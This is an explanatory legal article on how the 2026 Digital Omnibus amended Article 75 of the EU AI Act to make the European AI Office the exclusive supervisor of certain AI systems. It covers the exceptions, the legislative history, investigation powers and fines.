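# The Digital Omnibus and central supervision of AI systems by the European AI Office

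## Who supervised AI systems before, what the Commission proposed and how it became law

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a 2026 European Union law that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it changes who checks that companies follow the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions. The first is systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model underneath them. The second is systems that are, or are built into, the largest online platforms and search engines. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most other AI systems.

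Two different documents are called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) is the proposal, COM(2025) 836 of 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the law in force, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Council here is made up of ministers from the national governments. "Omnibus" is Brussels shorthand for one act that amends several rules.

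### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and go into many products. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. An AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Many systems may run on one model, and the companies that sell them often had no part in training it.

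A company's duties depend on its role. The provider develops a system or a model and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses a system in its work. For instance, a bank might buy a chatbot for its website from a software company that licensed the underlying model from an AI laboratory. The bank is then the deployer, the software company is the provider of the system, and the laboratory is the provider of the model. One company can hold more than one role. OpenAI, for example, trains its own models and also sells ChatGPT, which runs on them.

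The duties also grow with risk. The Act bans some practices outright, requires openness about chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other software alone. Its strictest duties, on matters such as documentation, data quality and human oversight, apply only to high-risk AI systems, of which there are two kinds. The first kind involves products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity check before sale. The second kind involves sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control.

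The Digital Services Act of 2022, a second relevant EU law, sets rules for online services. Its heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. The Commission itself oversees those duties. When such a platform builds in an AI assistant, the Commission therefore already supervises the platform, regardless of who supervises the assistant.

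### Two levels of supervision

The AI Act of 2024 split enforcement between the Commission and national authorities. Article 88 gave the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office does that work. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so legal texts sometimes name the Commission and sometimes the AI Office when they mean what is in practice the same supervisor.

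The AI Act left the supervision of AI systems mostly to the member states. It borrowed this approach from EU product law, under which national authorities check goods already on sale. Each country had to name a market surveillance authority, which, according to Marcelin, can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Each also had to name a notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale but does not assess systems itself. Other authorities may take over in special fields such as finance and law enforcement, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

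Marcelin calls the result a hybrid and reports that researchers think the decentralised part dominates and that enforcement could be uneven from country to country. The European AI Board, where each member state has a seat, can advise and coordinate but cannot overrule a national authority. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also relies on national authorities, but it requires them to cooperate on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop".

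Member states were slow to set up national supervision. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but by March 2026 the Commission's public list showed contact points for only eight of the 27. Countries missing from the list may have made some progress, but the gaps were a bad sign seven months after the deadline, since the law's main rules were due to apply that August.

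### Article 75 as it stood in 2024

Without a special rule, chatbots from the big AI developers would fall under both levels of supervision. The Commission would examine the model and a national authority would examine the assistant built on it, even though the same company develops both and holds the documents for both, and faults in one may come from the other.

Even before the Digital Omnibus, the 2024 Act provided for central supervision where one provider had developed both the model and the system. Under Article 75(1), the AI Office "shall have powers to monitor and supervise compliance" of such a system with the Act (text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). For those tasks, the Office was to have "all the powers of a market surveillance authority".

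Two further paragraphs covered cases in which the national authorities remained in charge. Some general-purpose systems can be used for a high-risk purpose without modification. If a national authority had reason to think that such a system broke the rules, it had to evaluate the system with the AI Office and inform the other authorities. If a national authority could not finish investigating a high-risk system because it could not get information about the underlying model, it could ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then had 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. Both paragraphs remain word for word in the European Commission's *Article 75*, an online edition of the amended text that marks every new passage.

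The first paragraph gave the AI Office powers without explicitly taking any away from the national authorities, so it was unclear whether both could act against the same chatbot. It mentioned monitoring and supervising, but not enforcement. It also did not mention platforms. Under the 2024 text, if a very large search engine added an assistant that ran on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the assistant, even though the Commission already supervised the search engine.

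### What the proposal of 19 November 2025 changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI as part of a wider package to simplify the EU's digital rules. A call for evidence on the package drew 513 responses and closed on 14 October 2025, five weeks before the proposal came out. Most of the text dealt with matters other than the AI Office. It would delay the duties for high-risk systems until standards and guidance were ready, reduce paperwork for mid-sized companies, relax the duty to train staff in AI, and widen the permission to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias.

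Point 25 of the proposal rewrote the first paragraph of Article 75, which had said that the AI Office would "have powers" where model and system came from the same provider. Under the European Commission's new wording, the Office "shall be exclusively competent for the supervision and enforcement" of such systems, which means that no other authority may act. A national authority that received complaints about a covered chatbot could no longer open its own case against the provider and would have to turn to the AI Office. The word "enforcement" was also new, and it made clear that the Office's job included orders and penalties.

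A second sentence added the platform rule, which would also give the AI Office sole charge of any AI system that is itself a very large platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, or is built into one. The rule would apply regardless of who made the model, and even if the system had no general-purpose model underneath. It would move supervision of the search engine's assistant in the example above to the AI Office.

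The proposal also narrowed the same-provider rule in one respect, by excluding systems related to Annex I products. It left the details of the AI Office's powers to an implementing act, a rule that the Commission would adopt later without a new vote of Parliament and Council.

In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission presented the changes as modest. It wrote that the new paragraph "reinforces" a competence the AI Office already had, and it prepared no impact assessment comparing different options because it considered the amendments as a whole "technical in nature". "Reinforces" is a defensible description of the same-provider rule, since the 2024 text had pointed the same way. It fits the platform rule less well, because that rule had no forerunner in Article 75 and moved a whole class of systems from national to EU supervision.

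### From proposal to law

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council must then approve an identical text. Usually Parliament and the Council each settle a negotiating position first, then meet with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to find a compromise. This time the institutions were in a hurry because the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and a law to postpone them would be of little use after that date.

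Cyprus, which held the rotating Council presidency in the first half of 2026, drafted the Council's position. Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, dates its three compromise drafts to 23 January, 28 January and 5 March. Ambassadors of the member states approved the position on 13 March. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported that the position as a whole "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions". Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties had a draft report by 9 February, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

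The two positions on Article 75 were close. *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, compared them shortly before the plenary vote. Both kept central supervision and extended it to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same corporate group. Both also added exceptions that would leave certain systems with national authorities, though in different ways. Only Parliament wanted a clause requiring that the AI Office have enough staff, money and technical resources.

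The trilogues began in April. Negotiators tried to finish that month but failed because they could not agree on Annex I, specifically whether AI in products already covered by EU safety laws should be regulated directly under the AI Act or only under those laws. The eventual compromise moved only machinery to regulation under sectoral safety law. For the other products concerned, the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties may be limited because another law already gives equal protection.

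The institutions reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that it followed nine hours of talks. Parliament approved the text on 16 June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. More than a quarter of those taking part abstained, but the vote covered the entire law, so the result is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI Office.

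In a note circulated on 22 June, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the Council's secretariat observed that Parliament's vote matched the compromise and suggested approving the law as an "A" item, which ministers pass without debate. The Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

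### How contested Article 75 was

The AI Office received less attention than the delayed deadlines and Annex I. The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), opens with three points, none of them about the AI Office: the postponed obligations, a ban on "nudifier" tools and AI-made child sexual abuse material, and the end of overlapping rules for machinery. Addleshaw Goddard included the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities among seven key points of the negotiating positions, but listed it last.

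The lawmakers accepted the AI Office's exclusive competence but changed the article's provisions on its scope and enforcement. The proposal had left the Office's enforcement powers to a later implementing act, whereas the final law sets out most of them in four new articles, 75a to 75d. The law also includes exceptions to the Office's competence and extends its reach within corporate groups. Parliament's demand for resources is included "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law doesn't promise a specific sum. These changes suggest that the member states and Parliament cared more about how the AI Office would use its new position than about whether it should have one.

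### When the new competence began

The law sets no separate starting date for Article 75, so the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 applies. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational safety body, lists the chapters that started earlier, and the one containing Article 75 is not among them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026) also dates the new competence to 2 August. The amendment replaced the 2024 version of the article's first paragraph six days before it was due to start, so that version never applied.

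The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement the day after. For now the AI Office mainly has two sets of rules to enforce for the systems it supervises. The first set bans certain practices and, since 2 December 2026, has included a new ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The second set requires transparency. For example, a chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. The strict duties for high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

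## Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75(1) of the AI Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), determines whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises an AI system. The AI Office supervises a system that meets either the same-provider rule in point (a) or the platform rule in point (b). Point (a) has a list of exceptions, and a closing passage deals with deployers.

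### The same-provider rule

The rule applies if an AI system is based on a general-purpose AI model and one provider, or several providers in "the same undertaking", developed both. The system's risk level and number of users don't matter. Estonia wanted to limit both rules to cases with cross-border aspects, according to *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), the Council of the EU's collection of remarks from 21 governments on a February 2026 draft. The final law has no such limit.

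The model has to be general-purpose. A system that runs on a narrow model, such as one trained only to spot faulty welds, falls outside the rule even if a single company made every part of it. The Netherlands expected general-purpose models to become easier for smaller organisations to develop. If so, the AI Office will supervise a larger share of the market without any change in the law.

The system must also be "based on" the model, a phrase the law does not define. A chatbot that passes every question to the model clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether an accounting program that uses the model only to draft reminder emails does, but Article 75 sets no minimum for the model's role, so a small one may be enough.

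The last condition concerns who developed the two. The Commission's proposal referred only to "the same provider". Poland saw a way around this: a developer could keep its model in one company and put its chatbot in another that depended on the first entirely. It wanted the text to treat the link between the two providers as "functional, not merely formal". The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) already went in that direction by adding providers "that are part of the same undertaking". (The document bears the date 12 February, later than the 28 January that Mondaq gives for the second draft.)

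Czechia and Italy raised concerns about the word "undertaking" in Article 75. Czechia pointed out that Article 99 of the AI Act, on fines, uses the word for a single offender, and that the addition would achieve nothing if the word meant the same in Article 75. Italy feared that countries would interpret it differently and that the AI Office and national authorities would then dispute who was in charge. It suggested "group" as an alternative if lawmakers meant all the companies within one economic perimeter.

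The final law keeps the word "undertaking" and still does not define it. The word is hard to read as meaning a single legal person, because the law refers to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", and one legal person cannot contain several providers. In EU competition law, "undertaking" has long meant an economic unit, which may consist of a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a summary of the new law, likewise describes providers in "the same corporate group".

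A wholly owned subsidiary is therefore a clear case, but minority stakes and joint ventures are less certain. If a cloud company owns a third of an AI laboratory and sells an assistant that runs on the laboratory's model, whether the AI Office supervises the assistant probably depends on how much control the company has over the laboratory. Article 75 contains no test for that control.

### The platform rule

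An AI system can meet the platform rule in two ways. It can "constitute" a designated platform or search engine, which might be true of a search engine that uses AI to write its own answers. It can also be "integrated into" one, like an assistant inside a social network or the system that ranks the network's posts.

Neither Article 75 nor its explanatory recital defines how close the connection must be. An assistant that a platform company places in its own app is clearly integrated. It is doubtful whether a shop's customer-service bot that answers through a platform's messaging feature is also integrated, since the platform may only carry the messages.

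The rule does not cover a service that is large enough to be designated but has not yet been. If a platform lost its designation, supervision of its AI systems would return to national authorities, except for systems that the same-provider rule also covers.

Germany supported central supervision for platforms. Ireland did not support it and proposed that the AI Office should act only where the authority in the platform's home country had taken no action on the same infringement. The final law does not include Ireland's condition.

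### Deployers

Under both rules, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If an insurance company uses ChatGPT to answer customers, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the insurer.

The Netherlands had pressed for a limit of this kind because it feared that the AI Office would inspect government bodies, police forces and courts that merely used a system built on a general-purpose model. The Council's February draft already restricted the same-provider rule to providers' duties, with an addition for deployers in the same undertaking, but its rule on platforms still covered every obligation under the Act. The final law applies one limit to both rules.

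For platforms, the limit can split supervision between the AI Office and a national authority. If a designated social network installs an assistant that an unrelated company develops and markets under its own name, the AI Office supervises that company as the assistant's provider. The network is only a deployer, so a national authority supervises how it uses the assistant, even though the Commission oversees the network under the Digital Services Act.

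### The exceptions

The Commission proposed a single exception, for Annex I products, and the final law adds several more. Several governments had asked for similar exceptions in February 2026, but Parliament also wanted exceptions, so the similarity does not prove where the final wording came from.

| Outside the same-provider rule | Earlier proposals and requests |
|---|---|
| Systems related to products covered by Annex I | Commission's proposal |
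| Critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply (Annex III, point 2) | Council draft of 12 February; the Netherlands |
| Systems provided by law enforcement or border management authorities | Austria and the Netherlands, in broader terms |
| Systems provided by financial institutions, where Article 74(6) applies | Germany, for credit scoring and insurance; Ireland asked for clarification |
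| Administration of justice (part of Annex III, point 8) | Austria and the Netherlands, in broader terms |
| Systems of EU institutions (recital 31 and Article 74(9)) | A recital in the Council draft of 12 February |

The exceptions in Article 75(1) apply only to point (a), so they do not limit the platform rule. If a designated online marketplace had a built-in system for scoring borrowers, the AI Office would supervise that system's provider, even if the provider were a bank. Article 74(6) conflicts with this reading because it assigns banks' high-risk systems to national financial supervisors. But the AI Office has the stronger claim, because its competence is "exclusive" and lawmakers attached the finance exception to only one of the two rules.

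The exception for EU institutions appears in Recital 31, not in Article 75 itself. Recitals explain a law without creating rules of their own, but this one refers to a binding provision, Article 74(9), which makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for supervising them. The recital covers systems "used by" EU institutions as well as those they provide. Taken literally, that would remove ChatGPT from the AI Office's supervision as soon as one EU agency used it. The more sensible reading is that the Data Protection Supervisor oversees the agency, while the AI Office oversees OpenAI.

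The governments did not get everything they asked for. The Netherlands also wanted national authorities to keep their powers over systems for public benefits and for migration and asylum. The final law has no exception for benefits, and its border exception depends on who provides the system. Austria wanted supervision of systems used in democratic processes to stay at national level, but the exception for point 8 covers only the administration of justice, not systems meant to influence elections. Austria also wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's bans in all cases, but under the final law the AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises.

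### Banks and police forces

Germany objected that central supervision would displace established financial supervisors. It asked to extend the exemption for Annex I products to two uses in Annex III: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

Ireland asked who would supervise a credit-scoring system under the draft if the provider had built it on its own generative model. Article 75(1) assigned supervision to the AI Office and Article 74(6) to a national authority, and the draft did not say which prevailed. The final law gives priority to Article 74(6), but only for systems "provided by" financial institutions. This exception depends on who provides the system, although Germany had asked for one based on what the system does. Ireland had also wanted the AI Act to define "financial institution", but the final law does not add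 a definition.

Credit scoring was already difficult to supervise. In an opinion of 13 March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026) described how two kinds of authority can examine closely linked models in the same bank. Banks use "internal models" to calculate how much capital they must hold, and EU banking law requires those models to play an essential role in approving credit. The AI Act classifies the scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not the internal models. A banking supervisor therefore checks the internal model and a market surveillance authority checks the scoring model, probably at different times, and their guidance may conflict.

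The opinion does not discuss the AI Office's exclusive competence, but it helps explain the value of the finance exception. Without the exception, the AI Office, which is not a financial supervisor, could have been the authority on the AI Act side. The exception does not remove the underlying conflict. The European Central Bank asked for an explicit legal basis to share information with market surveillance authorities, and conceded that even good information exchange would not fully resolve the problem. The final law leaves Article 74, the natural place for such a rule, unchanged.

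The clause that exempts banks also exempts police and border authorities, and it appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts the systems of all three "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions. Article 74(8), which Austria had cited in its request, covers the supervision of law enforcement and border systems. If the condition applied to all three groups, the exemption for police and border authorities would have no effect. Courts tend to avoid such readings, so the condition probably applies only to financial institutions.

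### Whether a general-purpose system can be high-risk

Austria made a more basic objection to the draft. It argued that the AI Office could not supervise any high-risk systems, because under the Act's definitions a general-purpose AI system cannot also be high-risk. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, but a high-risk system needs a specific intended purpose so that it can be tested against the requirements. Austria added that under Article 25, an organisation that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of the adapted system. An exception for Annex I products would therefore be unnecessary, because the rule never covered them.

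The argument fails because Article 75(1) covers AI systems based on general-purpose models and does not use the term "general-purpose AI system". A system based on such a model can have a single narrow purpose. If OpenAI sold a program that ran on GPT-5 and only ranked job applicants, the program would meet the same-provider rule and be high-risk under Annex III. Other parts of the final article confirm that lawmakers expected such cases, for example by requiring providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision to report serious incidents to it. The article's old heading mentioned general-purpose AI systems, which may explain Austria's reading, but the new heading refers only to "AI systems".

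Austria's point about Article 25 still matters in practice, because a recruitment agency that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system built on someone else's model. The same-provider rule then no longer applies, and a national authority supervises the system. The AI Office will therefore supervise high-risk systems under this rule mainly when model developers, or companies in the same undertaking, offer products for sensitive uses.

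### Six cases

The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot, and no exception applies. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation to national delegates two days after the proposal, gave ChatGPT as its example of the same-provider rule. Designating ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act would give the AI Office a second ground for supervising it.

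A national authority supervises a start-up that builds a travel-planning app on another company's model, because the start-up provides the app but not the model. If the model's developer bought the start-up, the two providers would belong to the same undertaking, and supervision would move to the AI Office even if the software stayed the same. Supervision could also move if the start-up retrained the model so heavily that it became the provider of a new general-purpose model, but Article 75 does not specify when that happens.

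The AI Office supervises an assistant built into a designated social network, whoever developed the model. If the network's owner also offers the assistant as a separate app, supervision of the app depends on who developed the model. The AI Office supervises the app under the same-provider rule if the owner developed the model, and a national authority supervises it if an unrelated company did, even if the app is otherwise identical to the built-in assistant.

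A bank that scores borrowers with its own model remains under its national financial supervisor. Many scoring models are simple statistical formulas rather than general-purpose models, so the same-provider rule does not apply to them. If the bank built its scoring system on its own general-purpose model, the finance exception would apply. If a technology company that is not a financial institution builds a scoring system on its own general-purpose model and sells the system to the bank, the AI Office supervises the company, and the national financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of the system.

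A police force that buys an analysis tool from a model developer is in a similar position. The developer provides the tool, so the exception for systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities does not apply. The AI Office supervises the developer, and a national authority supervises the police as deployer. CADE describes the exception as covering systems "used for" law enforcement, which would also put the developer under national supervision. This differs from the article's wording, though it is closer to what Austria wanted and has some support in recital 31, under which national authorities should keep responsibility where specific sectoral supervision exists. The exception does cover a police force that builds a tool on its own general-purpose model, a situation Austria considered likely.

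The final case is a factory robot with a built-in language model. The robot's maker will usually have licensed the model from an unrelated company, so the same-provider rule does not apply. If the maker developed the model itself, the AI Office still does not supervise the robot, because of the exception for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, but the exception covers the whole annex. If the language model has a safety function that makes it high-risk, most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, and machinery law is to set equivalent requirements. If the model only explains the controls to workers, that use does not make it high-risk, but it probably still counts as "related to" the machine, so a national authority would check that it met the Act's transparency rules.

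It is uncertain how far "related to" extends. The question matters well beyond factories because Annex I also lists the EU's radio equipment law, which covers smartphones. One company might make a phone, its preinstalled assistant and the model behind the assistant. If the assistant is "related to" the phone, national authorities would supervise the installed version and the AI Office would supervise the same assistant on the web. Lawmakers probably did not want that result, but the wording does not exclude it.

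## What the AI Office may do, and what limits it

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the procedure the AI Office follows when it suspects a breach, in Articles 75 to 75d of the AI Act. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion offers a chatbot that runs on its own model, and the chatbot does not tell users that they are dealing with a machine. That would breach the Act's transparency rules.

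### How a case starts

The AI Office can act on its own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file a complaint under Article 85. A national market surveillance authority can also ask the Office to look into a suspected breach. The authority sends its request through its country's single point of contact, names the company, describes the facts and gives "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. Within four months, the Office must either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

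After a refusal, the national authority can do little, because it cannot open its own case against the provider and Article 75 gives it no way to contest the decision. The procedure also depends on the contact points, which many member states were slow to set up. Lawmakers probably did not intend to create two procedures, but Article 75a(2) contains a shorter version of the same right, which requires only "reason to suspect" and mentions neither a contact point nor a deadline.

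Once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Office will also receive cases through providers' reports of serious incidents. It must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. According to the Council of the EU's February 2026 collection of government comments, Portugal asked how this would work when an incident happened in a particular member state. The final paragraph does not mention the country of the incident. If a system caused harm in Lisbon and its provider's legal representative was in Dublin, the Office would have to inform the Irish authority, but the paragraph would not expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one.

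The AI Office may open a formal investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and it must then notify the company. It can also gather evidence before opening one. Austria objected to the word "may", arguing that EU product law obliges authorities to correct non-compliance whether or not they have opened an investigation. The final law keeps the word, so the Office can choose its cases.

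### Information, access and inspections

The AI Office can request information from the developer in two ways. The developer can decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A request by decision is binding, and the developer can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Austria thought this distinction would weaken the Office, since ordinary market surveillance authorities can demand answers from the start. Any weakening is probably small, because the Office does not have to make a simple request first.

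For high-risk systems, the Act also gives supervisors access to technical documentation and training data, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient. For any system it supervises, the AI Office can order the company to provide access to the system, explain how it works and preserve relevant data and documents. Austria considered these orders redundant because market surveillance law already allowed them. Czechia thought every national authority should have the power to order companies to preserve data, but the final article gives this power expressly only to the AI Office.

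Officials may inspect a company remotely or on site. They may enter its business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. The Council of the EU's 12 February draft did not include the power to seal. Because officials may enter premises only in the EU, remote access matters more for developers whose engineers work elsewhere.

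Czechia asked whether officials could enter private homes. The final article, like the draft, refers to "business premises, land or property". It also ties inspections to the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which covers premises that a company uses for business. Officials might therefore be able to enter a founder's home office.

If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious the suspected breach is. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

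The AI Office may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act. This limit matters most for AI systems on very large platforms, which the Commission also supervises under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under recital 32, the platform's DSA risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for examining its AI systems, though the AI Office can still investigate. The Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, the AI Office could not use evidence about an AI assistant that the Commission had gathered under the DSA.

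The February draft barred the AI Office from demanding material protected by legal or journalistic privilege. The final Articles 75 to 75d contain no such clause, although recital 33 requires the Office to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU courts already protect correspondence with independent lawyers, so leaving out the clause probably makes the protection less visible rather than removing it.

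### Commitments and decisions

During the investigation, the developer may offer commitments, such as a permanent notice in the chat window. The AI Office can make them binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the developer breaks its commitments, or if the developer supplied incomplete or false information. Commitments appeal to the developer because the case ends without a finding that it broke the law.

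Austria wanted to delete the article on commitments. It argued that EU product law simply requires companies to correct faults, and that negotiated commitments might limit the Office's power to order corrections. Lawmakers kept the article but partly addressed the concern by listing corrective orders separately in the final law among the things the Office can enforce with daily penalties.

If there is no settlement, the AI Office must send the developer its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. The developer then has a right to be heard, and the 2019 regulation normally gives it at least ten working days to respond. It can also see the case file, on terms it negotiates with the Office or, if they disagree, on terms the Office sets. It cannot see the Office's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities.

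If the AI Office still finds a breach, it adopts a non-compliance decision, which can order the company to comply within a reasonable period and impose a fine. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it formally closes the case. It can also restrict a system or have it withdrawn or recalled, but must first notify the market surveillance authority of each country concerned. Spain had wanted a safeguard for national authorities that disagree with a decision but have to enforce it. Under the final articles, these authorities are notified and, "where appropriate", consulted, but they cannot veto a decision.

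### Fines and daily penalties

The final law limits the fines the AI Office can impose to the maximums in Article 99 of the AI Act. For most companies, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a share of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Breach | Ceiling | Maximum for the €10 billion developer |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| Other breaches of the Act, ignored orders, broken commitments | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
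| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |

The developer in the example could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million for the missing notice. The actual amount depends on factors such as how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The Commission had proposed extending this rule in full to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. The final law extends it to the second and third rows of the table but not to banned practices. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million for a missing notice, but €35 million, more than a third of its turnover, for a banned practice.

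The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments, which add up each day until the company complies. It can use them to enforce an inspection, a binding request for information, a commitment or a non-compliance decision. The ceiling is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", per day. The sensible reading is 5% of an average day's turnover. The developer's average daily turnover is about €27.4 million, so the penalty could reach about €1.37 million a day, and the total would pass €300 million after 219 days. Read literally, the phrase might allow 5% of annual turnover every day, or €500 million, but lawmakers are very unlikely to have meant that. Spain asked why the AI Office's daily penalties needed a cap when Article 99 has none for other operators, but the cap remained.

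The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and periodic penalties, so on appeal it can cancel, reduce or increase them. The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to act, and another five to enforce a final decision. It can recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules, but the fines go into the EU's general budget.

### Who should define the powers

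The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) left the AI Office's powers, procedures and penalties to a later implementing act, so the Commission would have written the rules for its own department.

The Council's February draft put the powers into the AI Act itself, but its Article 75e still required the Commission to "further define" them, including the power to impose penalties, by implementing act.

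Estonia objected that this went beyond what the EU treaties allow. It cited Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the legislature may leave only non-essential matters to the Commission. Estonia considered investigative powers, enforcement measures, judicial authorisation, fundamental rights and penalties generally essential, and would have let the Commission specify only technical or procedural details. Article 290 covers delegated acts, another kind of Commission rule, while Article 291 covers implementing acts. This error does not weaken Estonia's argument, because the limits on implementing acts are, if anything, tighter.

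The Netherlands likewise wanted the AI Office to face the same limits on fines as national authorities, and proposed writing those limits into Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models. Germany, by contrast, questioned whether all the new provisions were necessary and asked whether the law should leave more flexibility.

European Union lawmakers mostly followed Estonia and the Netherlands. Articles 75a to 75c now define the powers and penalties, and tie the fines to Article 99 without changing Article 101. Under Article 75d(3), the Commission "may" adopt implementing acts on practical arrangements for access to the file and the disclosure of information, but the AI Office does not need one to investigate or fine a company. Article 75c(8) requires the same implementing act to specify the limitation periods, including when they are interrupted, although Article 75d(3) does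 not mention them. This mismatch should cause little trouble at first, because no five-year period can run out before 2030.

### What national authorities must still do

National authorities keep a supporting role in the cases they can no longer run. They must cooperate actively with the AI Office and give it the assistance it needs, including during inspections. At its request, they may investigate or inspect on its behalf in their own territory, using their powers under national law. The Office must send copies of its information requests to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is situated, and must tell that authority before it inspects the company. It has no such duty to other authorities. Austria had pointed out that several authorities in one country may share responsibility for a single system.

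Sweden feared that large requests for help would disrupt its authorities' own work. The 2019 regulation lets an authority refuse another authority's request for enforcement measures in some circumstances, for instance if complying would seriously impair its own tasks. Sweden wanted an equivalent in the AI Act, but the final law has no such clause. An authority could argue that it "may" carry out an inspection for the AI Office and can therefore decline, but the general duty to assist uses "shall" and expressly mentions inspections.

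Ireland worried that authorities set up as independent bodies under national law might be less independent if the AI Office can ask them to investigate on its behalf. Like the draft, the final text leaves them under national law when they do this work, but it adds no guarantee of independence. Ireland also wanted the Office to consult national authorities before opening an investigation, partly to avoid duplicated work. The final law requires consultation only "where appropriate", which is firmer than the draft's "may consult".

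Malta wanted to allow requests for national investigations only where the nature or scale of the case justified them and there was reason to believe that someone had broken the rules. Lawmakers did not adopt that test, but they were more receptive to Poland's request for national involvement when enforcement involves public-sector AI systems. If the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant market surveillance authority must now assist it.

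### Testing before sale

The AI Office also has a role before some high-risk systems reach the market. Most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, but some biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions need an assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body. The AI Office is responsible for that assessment if the system falls under its supervision. This role will be narrow because Annex I products are outside the same-provider rule, and it will begin late because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

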